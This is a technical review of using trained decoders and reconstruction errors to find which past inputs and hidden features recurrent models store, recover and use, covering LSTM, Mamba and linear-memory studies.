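# Reconstruction errors as evidence of which past inputs and hidden features a recurrent model relies on

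## Recurrent models and three questions about their memory

A recurrent model reads a sequence one step at a time and stores what it keeps of earlier inputs in a state, a set of numbers whose size stays the same however long the sequence gets. To find out what the state retains, researchers can train a second network, called a decoder, to rebuild earlier inputs from it. The reconstruction error is the difference between the rebuilt inputs and the real ones. A low error can mean that the model relies on the input when it makes a decision, as researchers often assume, but the error can be just as low when the input leaves a trace in the state that nothing later reads.

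A robot arm faces several identical cups. A cube lies under one of them, the cups have changed places a few times, and the arm has to fetch the cube. The current camera image doesn't show where the cube is, so the choice of cup has to rest on what the camera saw earlier. *MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for tasks of this kind, in which a high-level model picks the next subgoal ("lift this cup") and a separate controller carries it out. The high-level model has direct access to the last eight camera frames, which cover about six seconds, and anything older can influence the choice only through the state. If the arm lifts the right cup, an outsider can't tell from that alone what the choice relied on. The state may have held the cube's position, updated at every swap, or it may have held the first placement and some record of the swaps. The choice may also have been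 a lucky guess, which is not rare with only a handful of cups.

Park and colleagues point out that success alone does not establish which past information the model uses, so they tested the effect of changing its state. Over 16 tasks, the full system succeeded in 57.3% of episodes. Success fell to 26.8% when they cleared the state before each decision and rebuilt it from the last eight frames, and to 36.6% when they swapped in the state from another episode of the same task. These drops show that the state matters, but part of the first may come from disrupting a model trained to use memory, since a version trained from the start without recurrent memory reached 38.2%. Neither change isolates the model's memory of the cube, because each replaces the entire state.

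The same puzzle comes up with text. In *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, Madsen (2019) trained three recurrent networks to complete words as someone types. When "grammar" first appeared in a passage, none of them suggested it before the fourth letter. When it appeared again, one network suggested it after a single letter. Something in the earlier text, presumably the first "grammar", improved the prediction, but the prediction alone does not show which words were responsible.

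### The recurrent update

Two equations describe all these models in outline:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the state after that input, and $y_t$ is the output, for instance a score for each cup or a probability for each next letter. Training sets the functions $f$ and $g$, and the model applies the same two functions at every step. In the robot system, $g$ also receives the eight recent frames. An input at lag $k$, meaning $k$ steps back, has been through $k$ further updates, each of which can alter or erase what is left of it. Some loss is unavoidable in long enough sequences, because a state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ histories, and beyond that number different pasts must end in the same state.

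The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, controls this loss with gates: learned numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much the network writes to, keeps in or reads from the state. In the form that Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give, with $h_t$ for the cell output and the usual choice of tanh, the equations are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{cell input}\\
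i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned weights, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The cell input $z_t$ is the candidate for storage, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell state. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, so despite its name, a value near 1 means that most of the old state is kept. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. The state in the general equation corresponds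 here to the pair $(c_t, h_t)$.

Small differences in the forget gate greatly change how long the cell state retains information. If one component of the gate stays at 0.9, about half a percent of what the network wrote to the corresponding component of $c_t$ remains after 50 steps; at 0.99, about 60 percent remains. An early input can also have an indirect effect, because $h_{t-1}$ feeds into every gate and into the cell input. It can therefore shape what the network writes and erases much later, even after its own contribution to $c_t$ has faded.

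State-space models such as Mamba use a simpler update, which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, write as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

The matrix $A_t$ does roughly the work of the forget gate, $B_t$ that of the input gate and $C_t$ that of the output gate. In Mamba they vary with the current input, but the old state enters only through a multiplication by $A_t$. Starting from a state of zeros, one can therefore unroll the recurrence into a plain sum:

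$$h_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{t-k+1} B_{t-k}\, x_{t-k}$$

Each past input has its own term, which is not possible in an LSTM. This separation holds only within a single layer, because in a stack of layers the $x_t$ of an upper layer is the output of a lower one and already mixes many earlier inputs.

According to Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, most modern recurrent models fit this form; exceptions include xLSTM, a recent descendant of the LSTM. The robot system uses a version of the form called Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix $M$. For each piece of a frame, the network computes a key $k$ (where to write), a value $v$ (what to write) and two gates $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Rearranged, the update is $M_i = \alpha_i (I - \beta_i k_i k_i^{\top}) M_{i-1} + \beta_i k_i v_i^{\top}$. The bracketed term removes some of what the matrix stored under that key before the new value is added.

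### Recurrent models in 2025 and 2026

Purely recurrent language models have stayed fairly small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that Mamba and its relatives have under 15 billion parameters. The large systems are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with attention, a mechanism that keeps earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) as separate entries and looks them up when needed. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of model releases up to September 2026. They classed 17 of the 27 releases from 2026 as hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and none from 2022 and 2023. These counts overstate the spread of recurrence because they include models that only mix two kinds of attention. Kimi K3 and the main Qwen3.8 models do use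 recurrence, with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. All eleven strong open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared have some way of looking up individual tokens.

Hybrid models complicate the study of the recurrent state because past inputs can reach the output through either the state or the attention layers. An item missing from the state may still decide the answer because an attention layer retrieved it. The two paths also interact, as *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the recurrent layers in such models help build the query that the attention layers use to search.

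The other main use of recurrent models is in agents that act on partial observations. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) explains that when a single observation does not reveal the whole situation, a policy that responds only to that observation generally does worse than one with memory. On the standard interpretation, the model's state approximates a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the agent cannot see, given its observations and actions so far. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) supports this interpretation with experiments in which the states of trained agents carried a great deal of information about the belief over task-relevant variables.

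A belief is a hidden feature, a quantity the model has computed and holds in its state, not a raw input. An agent that tracks the cube correctly does not need to keep any images of the shuffle. A decoder might then fail badly at reconstructing those images from a state that contains exactly what the agent needs. This is one reason to decode earlier states and hidden features as well as inputs.

### Decoders and reconstruction errors

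A decoder takes the state at step $t$ and returns an estimate $\hat{x}_{t-k}$ of the input at lag $k$. For images, sensor readings and other continuous inputs, the usual reconstruction error is the squared difference, averaged over $N$ test cases:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \lVert x_{t-k} - \hat{x}_{t-k} \rVert^2$$

For letters, words and other discrete inputs, one counts how often the decoder names the right one:

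$$\mathrm{Acc}_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[\hat{x}_{t-k} = x_{t-k}]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Some test tasks fix the relevant lag in advance. In Copy-$k$, a task from Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, the agent has to output the observation from exactly $k$ steps ago, so we would expect a good score at that lag. In ordinary tasks, the relevant lag isn't known in advance.

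Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, applied the discrete version to networks that predict text letter by letter. They held the weights fixed and trained a separate decoder for each lag and layer. In a network trained on Shakespeare, decoding accuracy declined steadily with lag, at different rates for different letters. The decoders recovered "q" comparatively well, although the network was poor at predicting when a "q" would come next; the reverse was true of "y". How well a state preserves a letter is evidently a poor indicator of how well the network predicts that letter.

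The decoder can also supply part of a good reconstruction. Nota, Wong and Thomas, in *Auto-Encoding Recurrent Representations*, trained a robot vacuum's state so that a decoder could unroll it into past camera images. In 20 episodes of a simulated docking task, they found the rebuilt images nearly pixel-perfect. But the state had 512 components, which is only 16,384 bits even at 32 bits each, while a single 84-by-84 greyscale image at 8 bits per pixel takes 56,448. The state therefore cannot have contained one arbitrary image in full, let alone an episode. Docking runs look much alike, so the decoder's weights can supply the dock's appearance while the state supplies, say, the robot's path towards it.

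### Stored, recoverable, used

An item $x_{t-k}$ is *stored* if the state $h_t$ carries information about it, whether or not anything can read that information out. This means that, for at least some states, knowing the state changes the probability distribution over the item, so $p(x_{t-k} \mid h_t) \neq p(x_{t-k})$.

An item is *recoverable* if a given decoder can rebuild it from the state better than it could without the state. A stronger decoder may recover what a weaker one misses, so recoverability is a property of the state and decoder together. The comparison without the state excludes whatever the decoder could have guessed anyway. *Before the Choice* (2026), which studies what language models represent before a choice, treats such reconstruction baselines as part of what a claim means, and that seems right here too.

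A model *uses* an item if changing the item, or changing what the state holds of it, would change the model's decision. Using an item need not improve the decision. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu ran a Mamba-2 model on texts four times as long as its training texts and compared its predictions with and without the opening tokens. The opening tokens still strongly influenced predictions thousands of tokens later, at lengths where the model's predictions had become worse.

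A model can store an item without using it, and it can use an item that a particular decoder cannot recover. Suppose a state records whether the cube went left or right in the signs of two numbers, with equal signs for left and opposite signs for right, and all four combinations are equally common. A decoder that can only add up weighted components does no better than chance. If the rest of the model ignores both numbers, the item is stored but not used. If the model multiplies them and acts on the sign of the product, the item is used, but that decoder still cannot recover it.

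*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of an item that is recoverable without being used. A feed-forward network adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. One internal unit holds $i+j$, another holds $k$, and a third holds the full sum, which is the only unit the output reads. A decoder recovers $k$ perfectly from the unit that holds it alone, yet overwriting that unit does not change the output. The network still uses $k$, because changing $k$ in the input changes the sum, but it does not use this copy. $k$ would be recoverable but not used at all if the output were rewired to read only the unit holding $i+j$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes such unused information in real networks as "leftover" information from earlier processing.

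Anything a decoder can recover from the state is stored there, provided the decoder's advantage holds up on fresh data. But a model can use an input without storing it, even if the model is purely recurrent and inputs affect the output only through the state. Suppose the state keeps only whether two independent tosses of a fair coin matched. Knowing whether they matched doesn't change the even odds on either toss, so the state stores neither toss by itself. Yet changing one toss changes the state and may change the decision. The state stores the match, which is a hidden feature. A hybrid model can use an input that leaves no trace in the state.

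Given these definitions, the first step is to train a decoder, either on a frozen network (a trained network whose weights stay fixed) or as part of training the recurrent model itself. The decoder's errors mean little until they are compared with what it could do without the state. It makes sense to ask whether a low error is evidence of use only after that comparison. The answer then needs checking against gate values, attribution methods (which give each input a share of or an influence on one output), and interventions on the state, such as the swaps by Park and colleagues.

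## Training a decoder to rebuild past inputs from a frozen network

Training a decoder on a frozen network takes six steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run the network over many sequences and save its states along with the inputs.
3. Choose a target: the input at one lag, the whole input sequence, or a hidden feature.
4. Train the decoder on the states from some of the sequences.
5. Test the decoder on states from the remaining sequences.
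6. Break the errors down by lag, layer and kind of item.

Training and test data should be split by whole text, not by time step. The states at steps 500 and 501 of one text come from nearly the same history, so a decoder trained on one state could rebuild past inputs from the other just by recognising the text.

Which numbers to save depends on the model. Koppula and colleagues saved the cell state $c_t$ of each LSTM layer. A Mamba layer carries forward its recurrent state and a small buffer of the layer's last four inputs, which feeds a short convolution. In either case, the decoder needs all the entries at once. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), which deals with large hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3, explains that many tokens can contribute to the same entries, so a single entry need not correspond to any particular word or fact. In such hybrids, a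 decoder that receives only the recurrent state lacks the information stored by the attention layers.

### Why the weights stay frozen

If the decoder's training also adjusts the recurrent model, the model learns to store the information used to rebuild past inputs. A low error then shows what the model can learn to store, which may be far more than it stored before.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) illustrate how large the difference can be in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained a language model built on DeltaNet, the recurrent layer that Gated DeltaNet is based on, and had it read a passage and then predict each token of that passage given the correct preceding tokens. On passages of 4,096 tokens, it predicted about 50% of tokens correctly, roughly the same as without having seen the passage. After fine-tuning on copying, it predicted 99.8% correctly with a state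 of the same size.

The fine-tuning changed both how the model writes to its state and how it reads from it, so the jump doesn't show whether the original state lacked the passage or held it in a form that the rest of the model couldn't retrieve. If a decoder trained on the frozen original recovered the passage, that would show the original state held it. The copying model is also a poor substitute for the original, since its accuracy at predicting text it had not already read fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

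There is little reason to expect a language model to store its whole input. Predicting the next token usually requires only a few earlier tokens, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) concludes that next-token training does not guarantee that an internal state retains the rest.

Some projects use both kinds of training. *ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) aims to compress text into codes from which a decoder can rebuild it. Li trained the decoder on 7 billion tokens with the encoder frozen, then trained both together on another 3 billion. This suits a compression system, but scores from the second stage measure the adapted encoders and can't be applied to the original language models.

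### One lag at a time or the whole sequence

When each lag $k$ and layer $\ell$ has its own decoder, as in the work by Koppula and colleagues, the usual training loss, with $q_\phi$ for the probability that the decoder assigns and $\phi$ for its weights, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{k,\ell}(\phi) = -\sum_t \log q_\phi\big(x_{t-k} \mid h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Each decoder receives only the state as input, so the error at lag 5 doesn't depend on whether another decoder reconstructed lag 4 correctly. The drawback is that each combination of lag and layer needs its own decoder, so even ten lags and four layers require forty.

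The alternative is a single decoder that writes out the whole sequence of $n$ tokens from the final state:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log q_\phi\big(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}, h_n\big)$$

A decoder that predicts one token at a time scales to long texts, but it also sees the preceding tokens and can often guess the next word from those alone. In testing, it usually has to continue from its own output, so one dropped word shifts everything after it by one position. Comparing the texts position by position then makes little sense, so researchers tend to use measures of overlap instead.

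Li's decoder rebuilds the newest token first and works backwards, so the position of its first mistake measures how many recent tokens it can recover from the code. With a transformer encoder and codes of 1,024 numbers, it averaged between 6.5 and 10.9 correct tokens before the first mistake, for texts from 8 to 256 tokens long. A decoder that starts with the oldest token doesn't give this measurement, because it may go wrong at the start of a long text even if the state holds the end perfectly.

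Li found that when a decoder rebuilds the input backward, the newest token is the hardest to rebuild, although one would expect the state to hold it best. This happens because the decoder has no neighbouring words to help it with that token, which shows how much it normally relies on context.

Li also tried Mamba-2 models as encoders. The smaller one's recurrent state has about 4.7 million numbers, which Li compressed to 4,096 before decoding, partly by averaging. Although this code was four times as wide as the transformer's, it only approached the transformer's accuracy on short texts. The result is weak evidence about the full Mamba-2 state, since the averaging may have destroyed much of its information.

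### How large the decoder should be

Koppula and colleagues tried a range of decoder sizes and generally got the best results when the decoder had at least as many parameters as the recurrent weights and input projection combined. A larger decoder can also predict past inputs better without the network's state, which makes it more important to compare the results with those of a decoder that isn't given the state.

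Li also trained a second kind of network to read the codes directly and continue the text, in one case starting from Llama-3-8B, a language model about sixty times as large as the original decoder. This network classified news articles by topic with 74.3% accuracy. Llama-3-8B without this training scored about the same, 73.0%, on text that the original decoder had rebuilt from codes. On supplying the exact last word of a passage, the trained network scored only 10.0%, against 72.5% from the rebuilt text. Training on the task itself raised its score to 20.1%. The small decoder could evidently recover exact words that the much larger network mostly could not. Part of the gap may instead arise because the small decoder worked from codes of separate short chunks, while the large network received codes computed over all the preceding text.

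A transformer's input can be recovered without training a decoder. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states, and uses this to rebuild a prompt exactly. At each position in turn, the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the hidden state recorded there. This requires the hidden state at every position. Someone who has only the final state of a recurrent model would have to try entire sequences, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives more than $10^{18}$ sequences of length four. A trained decoder avoids this search but may miss inputs that the search would have found.

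A decoder can also be trained to predict a hidden feature instead of the input, if the researcher can compute the feature's true value. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, did something similar without a decoder, in networks with a separate external memory. They guessed the strategy that a network used to reverse a sequence or work out a sum, labelled each memory cell with the value it should hold if the guess was right, and plotted the cells in two dimensions. Cells with the same label formed clear clusters when the guess was good but were jumbled when it was bad. This method is quick, but it relies on judging a plot by eye, whereas a decoder gives an error that others can check.

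### Letters in GRUs and LSTMs

Koppula and colleagues called their grid of accuracies a memory signature. They computed it for LSTMs and for gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler design that merges the cell state and the output into one vector. The text came from Shakespeare's complete works or the *Wall Street Journal*. The decoders were fully connected networks, trained on the same part of each corpus as the network under study and tested on that corpus's evaluation part.

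As the state of a one-layer network grew from 80 to 640 numbers, the decoders recovered earlier letters much more accurately, and the network's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 15%. The better memory may not explain the better predictions, because a larger network also has more weights with which to compute them. Recall and prediction also differed for single letters. The network that retained "q" well predicted it badly, and did the reverse with "y", and Koppula and colleagues saw the same divergence in their other models. They suggest that the network predicts "y" well because the letter is common and doesn't need to keep a strong memory of it. As for "q", the letter after it is nearly always "u", so a network benefits from registering a "q" it has just read, even if it could not have predicted it. That would explain good recall at the shortest lags, though not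 at longer ones.

In a network with four layers of 320 units, recall fell from each layer to the next. Koppula and colleagues offer two explanations: the upper layers may hold the letters in a form too tangled for the decoders to recover, or each layer may discard what the network doesn't need. To test the first, they doubled the depth of the decoders for the third and fourth layers, which improved accuracy by less than 5%. This is only weak evidence for discarding, because a deeper decoder of the same type, trained on the same data, may fail in the same way.

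Koppula and colleagues found the reverse pattern in Listen-Attend-Spell, a speech recogniser with a stack of LSTM layers that process audio and a further LSTM that writes the transcript letter by letter. In the audio stack, the decoders recovered letters much better from the last layer than from the first. Koppula and colleagues describe this as the stack accumulating knowledge of its inputs, but its inputs are sounds, and it has to work out the letters. In the terms used here, the letters are inputs to the language model and hidden features of the audio stack. We might therefore expect them to become harder to recover with depth in the language model and easier in the audio stack.

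*Refit the Probe* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used probes, small decoders for a single property, to compare layers in Mamba, other recurrent networks and transformers. When the property was whether a string had contained an odd number of ones so far, it was hard to decode from the early layers of Mamba and the other recurrent networks, but almost perfectly decodable from the last layer. In the same types of network, the current depth of nested brackets became gradually easier to decode from layer to layer. The layer profile therefore depends on the property being decoded, although researchers often treat it as characteristic of an architecture. A statement such as "upper layers remember less" makes sense only if it specifies what is remembered.

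A network's training data also affects what it retains. Koppula and colleagues took an LSTM trained on Shakespeare and trained it further on 5% of the newspaper corpus. Its signature then resembled that of an LSTM trained on the newspaper from the start, including the weak memory for "k", "l" and "m". They judged the resemblance by eye, but the network's perplexity on newspaper text also fell from 6.79 to 4.11, closer to the 3.44 of the LSTM trained only on the newspaper.

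### Words and numbers in Mamba

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, applied the method to pretrained language models. They froze Mamba models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, ran each on a text and saved the final state of every layer. The decoder was a second copy of the same pretrained model. It started from the saved state instead of an empty one, and they trained it to reproduce the text from the beginning.

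Because the decoder starts from the same weights, it can already process states in this format and model English text. Hossain and colleagues trained it on the non-copyrighted parts of the Pile, the dataset used to train Mamba. They trained a separate decoder for each text length (4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens), so that no decoder had to handle a length it had not been trained on.

They used two scores. ROUGE F1, given here out of 100, measures the overlap between the original and the rebuilt text, and combines the share of rebuilt tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that reappear. The omission rate of a token $w$ compares how often it occurs in the two texts:

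$$\text{omission}(w) = 1 - \frac{f_{\text{rebuilt}}(w)}{f_{\text{original}}(w)}$$

Because it only counts occurrences, a word that reappears in the wrong place doesn't count as omitted.

For the smallest model, the overlap was nearly perfect at four tokens and fell by about a third at 256. The fall was steeper for some kinds of text:

| Test text (130M model) | F1 at 4 tokens | F1 at 256 tokens |
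|---|---|---|
| Mixed text from the Pile | 98.6 | 66.6 |
| Mathematics exercises | 99.9 | 41.6 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 99.7 | 65.3 |
| Tweets in African American Vernacular English | 99.6 | 59.7 |

The decoder hardly needs the recurrent state to rebuild four-token texts, because Mamba's convolution buffer holds each layer's last four inputs, which is the entire text. The scores at that length are therefore less impressive than they look. At 256 tokens, the decoder does need the recurrent state. The two sets of tweets are matched pairs that express the same content in different dialects, so the 5.6-point gap is unlikely to come from the subject matter.

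In newswire text cut into pieces of 256 tokens, the decoders for the 130M and 1.4B models left out numbers significantly more often than any other part of speech, omitting 50.8% and 22.7% of them respectively. Most of the wrong numbers were far from correct, typically needing two changes although they were only two or three characters long. The average error in the newswire text was 8.4 times the true value for the smallest model and 2.0 times for the largest. Hossain and colleagues conclude that larger models preserve magnitudes better, but their figures for 256-token texts from the Pile don't support this: the average error was 89.8 times the true value for the 130M model, 3.2 times for the 790M model and 53.8 times for the 1.4B model. A few very large errors can dominate an average of this kind.

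Among named entities, organisations had the highest omission rates, at 35.8% for the smallest model and 12.3% for the largest. This result is weaker than the one for numbers. In the smallest model, organisations differed significantly from places and miscellaneous names, but not from people. They did not differ significantly from words that are not names in either model.

A test on artificial input shows how hard it is to tell whether the state lost information or the decoder failed to recover it. The 130M model scored 0.5 when the input was a string of 256 random numerals, compared with 66.5 for ordinary text. Lack of room in the state can't explain the drop, because the model's layers together carry over 700,000 numbers forward, while 256 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 contain only about 4,000 bits.

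Lindqvist and Orvieto found the same in practice when they trained single recurrent layers to copy random tokens. The layers reproduced roughly one token for every 30 numbers in the state. If Mamba is comparable, one layer of the 130M model could learn to hold about 800 random tokens. But a large enough state does not guarantee accurate copying. Of 4,096 random tokens, the simplest linear-attention layer reproduced 3,743, while Kimi Delta Attention, with a state of the same size, reproduced only 1,988 because many of its channels kept erasing what they had stored. The failure on random numerals must therefore come from what Mamba learned to write to its state or what the decoder learned to read from it. The decoder had trained on ordinary text, in which long strings of random numerals are presumably very rare, so it could be responsible for much of the failure.

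In the other test, the text was a single token repeated between 4 and 256 times. The decoder for the 130M model produced the right token in over 90% of cases at every length, but except at length 4 it typically kept repeating the token until it hit the 300-token limit. This failure to stop looks like the repetition loops that language models often fall into. Each decoder was trained on texts of only one length, with the end marker always in the same place, so it could have learned when to stop without any information from the state. If the failure is such a loop, we can't infer from it whether the state retains how often the token occurred.

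Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors may account for some of the losses. They argue that the effect can't be serious because their method reproduces earlier findings, such as Mamba retaining less of longer texts. This is only partly reassuring, since a decoder's own mistakes would also accumulate over longer texts. The comparison between model sizes has a similar weakness, because the decoder grows along with the model and its state. At lengths 64 and 256, the 790M model even scored better than the 1.4B model. Training one larger decoder, or several of different sizes, to convergence on each frozen model would help separate decoder errors from the model's own losses. This would take a lot of compute, since the 1.4B decoder alone took several weeks to train on one GPU.

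The study included no downstream task, so it did not test whether Mamba answers questions worse when they depend on numbers the decoder lost. The omission rates therefore indicate what can be recovered, but not what the model uses. They also cover only one family of models, although Hossain and colleagues expect the approach to work on other recurrent designs such as RWKV.

### Early and late positions

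The Mamba study leaves it unclear which positions in a text are lost most often. Hossain and colleagues write in the main text that tokens at the beginning are lost up to six times as often as those at the end, which they take as confirmation of a known bias towards recent inputs. But in the caption of the figure meant to show this, they write that later positions have more errors. The two statements could describe different things, because a decoder that writes from beginning to end and continues from its own output tends to accumulate errors, and so would make more of them late in the text even if the state held all positions equally well. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is poor evidence for either pattern.

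Other experiments suggest that recurrent models differ in which positions they recall best. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found that Mamba recalled the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle. They traced the good recall of the beginning to a small set of channels that retain early tokens. In the copying experiments by Lindqvist and Orvieto, three designs that overwrite old entries selectively (DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention) copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. For plain linear attention and a version with a separate forget gate for each channel, the ratio was 0.88. These were single layers trained to copy, so the exact ratios won't carry over to language models, but they show that the positions copied best vary with the update rule.

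### Rare words and numbers

Hossain and colleagues examined a sample of Mamba's training data to find out why the model loses numbers in particular. Numbers are common as a class, with 9.0 million occurrences in the sample, but each of the 643,000 different numbers occurs only 14 times on average. Determiners such as "the" and "a", which had the lowest omission rates, occur about 16,000 times each. Omission rates were also higher for texts to which Mamba assigned lower probability.

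The link between omission and rarity is plausible but loose. For the 1.4B model, punctuation was among the most omitted categories after numbers, well ahead of verbs and adjectives, although the average punctuation mark is more common than the average verb or adjective. The kind of text also seems to matter. The tokens most often omitted from the Pile include "Suppose", "List" and "What", which are common words but look like the openings of mathematics exercises. They may have been omitted because of the surrounding text. Hossain and colleagues could not check the link for dialect because they had no tool for labelling dialects in the training data.

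Even a firm link could arise either because Mamba writes common words to its state more reliably or because the decoder supplies them from its own knowledge of English, whatever the state contains. Lindqvist and Orvieto provide some support for the first explanation. Their single layers copied natural text more accurately than random tokens, even though they were poor at predicting new text, so knowledge of English can explain little of the advantage. However, those layers learned to write and read together, unlike a decoder trained on a frozen network.

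The decoder may be filling in common words from its own training rather than recovering them from Mamba's state, and a different recovery method gives this explanation some support. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used no trained decoder and instead searched for inputs that would reproduce the hidden states of GPT-2, a transformer. The pattern was reversed: the search recovered content words almost perfectly and failed mostly on frequent function words, which have many close neighbours in the model's vocabulary space. GPT-2 differs from Mamba in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a search of this kind doesn't learn to fill in "the" where a sentence seems to need it. A decoder trained on the same texts without the state would show how much of Mamba's apparent memory for common words comes from such guessing.

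## Building the reconstruction of past inputs and states into the model

A decoder trained on a frozen network can recover only what the network happened to keep. Researchers can instead train the recurrent model itself so that its past inputs and states stay recoverable. They have mostly done this to lengthen the model's memory or make training easier, and a readable record of the past was a by-product.

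### A linear memory that runs backwards

The simplest design is the linear autoencoder for sequences. Carta, Sperduti and Bacciu (2020), in *Encoding-based Memory Modules for Recurrent Neural Networks*, write it with a state $m_t$ and three matrices:

$$m_t = A x_t + B m_{t-1}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} x_t \\ m_{t-1} \end{bmatrix} = C m_t$$

The first equation adds an input to the state. The second splits the state into the latest input and the state before it. Applying $C$ again to the rebuilt $m_{t-1}$ gives $x_{t-1}$ and $m_{t-2}$, and repeating this leads back to the first input.

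Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, gives the matrices directly, without gradual training. The history at step $t$ is one long vector with the newest input first and zeros in the unused places, $\xi_t = (x_t, x_{t-1}, \dots, x_1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and the histories from the training data form the rows of a matrix $\Xi$. In the decomposition $\Xi = V \Sigma U^{\top}$, the columns of $U$ are the directions that account for most of the content of these histories. The state holds the coordinates of the history along those directions, so $m_t = U^{\top} \xi_t$. If the columns of $U$ span every history in the data, $U m_t$ returns the whole history.

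The model has to update these coordinates without keeping $\xi_t$ itself. Let $P$ be the matrix that puts a new input in the first place and $R$ the matrix that moves every older input one place back, so that $\xi_t = P x_t + R\,\xi_{t-1}$. Multiplying by $U^{\top}$ gives

$$m_t = U^{\top} P\, x_t + U^{\top} R\, U\, m_{t-1}$$

and therefore $A = U^{\top} P$ and $B = U^{\top} R\, U$. The decoder $C$ consists of $A^{\top}$ stacked on $B^{\top}$, and the input at lag $k$ is $\tilde{x}_{t-k} = A^{\top} (B^{\top})^k m_t$.

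Exact reconstruction needs as many numbers in the state as there are independent directions among the histories. Even a single training sequence of 100 numbers requires a state of 100 numbers if its first number is nonzero. A smaller state keeps only the strongest directions, so the reconstruction has some error. The inputs alone determine which directions are strong, so a faint pattern is among the first to be lost, even if the task depends on it.

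Carta, Sperduti and Bacciu (2020), in *Short-Term Memory Optimization in Recurrent Neural Networks by Autoencoder-based Initialization*, started networks from this solution and used them to classify handwritten digits. The networks had 128 numbers in the state and read each image as a sequence of 784 pixels. Separate linear decoders reconstructed the pixels at lags up to 300 from the state. Their errors were smallest on the network that started from the autoencoder and larger on an LSTM. Linear decoders favour a linear memory, though, so the LSTM may have stored more than they recovered. Yet an LSTM of the same size classified 97.8% of the digits correctly in earlier work, close to the 98.5% that the autoencoder-initialized network reached after further training.

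They also kept the autoencoder fixed and trained only a classifier on its state. A linear classifier reached 86.6% and a small feedforward network reached 97.9%. Both classifiers used the same state, so the reconstruction error was the same for both and could not have shown which one made better use of that state.

### Storing hidden features

A linear memory can store anything that comes as a vector, including quantities the network has computed. Bacciu, Carta and Sperduti (2018), in *Linear Memory Networks*, used it in this way, with one part of the network to compute features and another to remember them:

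$$h_t = \tanh(W^{xh} x_t + W^{mh} m_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = W^{hm} h_t + W^{mm} m_{t-1}$$

The memory receives $h_t$ instead of $x_t$, so running it backwards returns earlier hidden features, such as the cube's position five steps ago. Breaking the error down by component shows which computed features last and which fade, but the components are unlabeled, so someone still has to find out what each one represents. A decoder may also recompute an old feature from inputs the state retains, in which case the feature itself did not persist.

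Training begins with a network that has no compressed memory and instead keeps its last $k$ hidden vectors in full, each with its own weight matrix $W_i$. The next step fits a linear autoencoder to the hidden vectors this network produces. The weights of both then go into the final network, whose connection from memory to features starts out as

$$W^{mh} = [\,W_1 \;\cdots\; W_k\,]\, U_k$$

where $U_k$ is the part of the decoder that rebuilds the last $k$ hidden vectors. At this point the reconstruction is part of the computation that leads to the decision: the network in effect rebuilds its earlier features and weighs them. If the rebuilt $h_{t-3}$ is wrong, the error passes through $W_3$ into the new features. Even so, good reconstruction at lag 3 doesn't establish use, because $W_3$ may be close to zero for some of the features.

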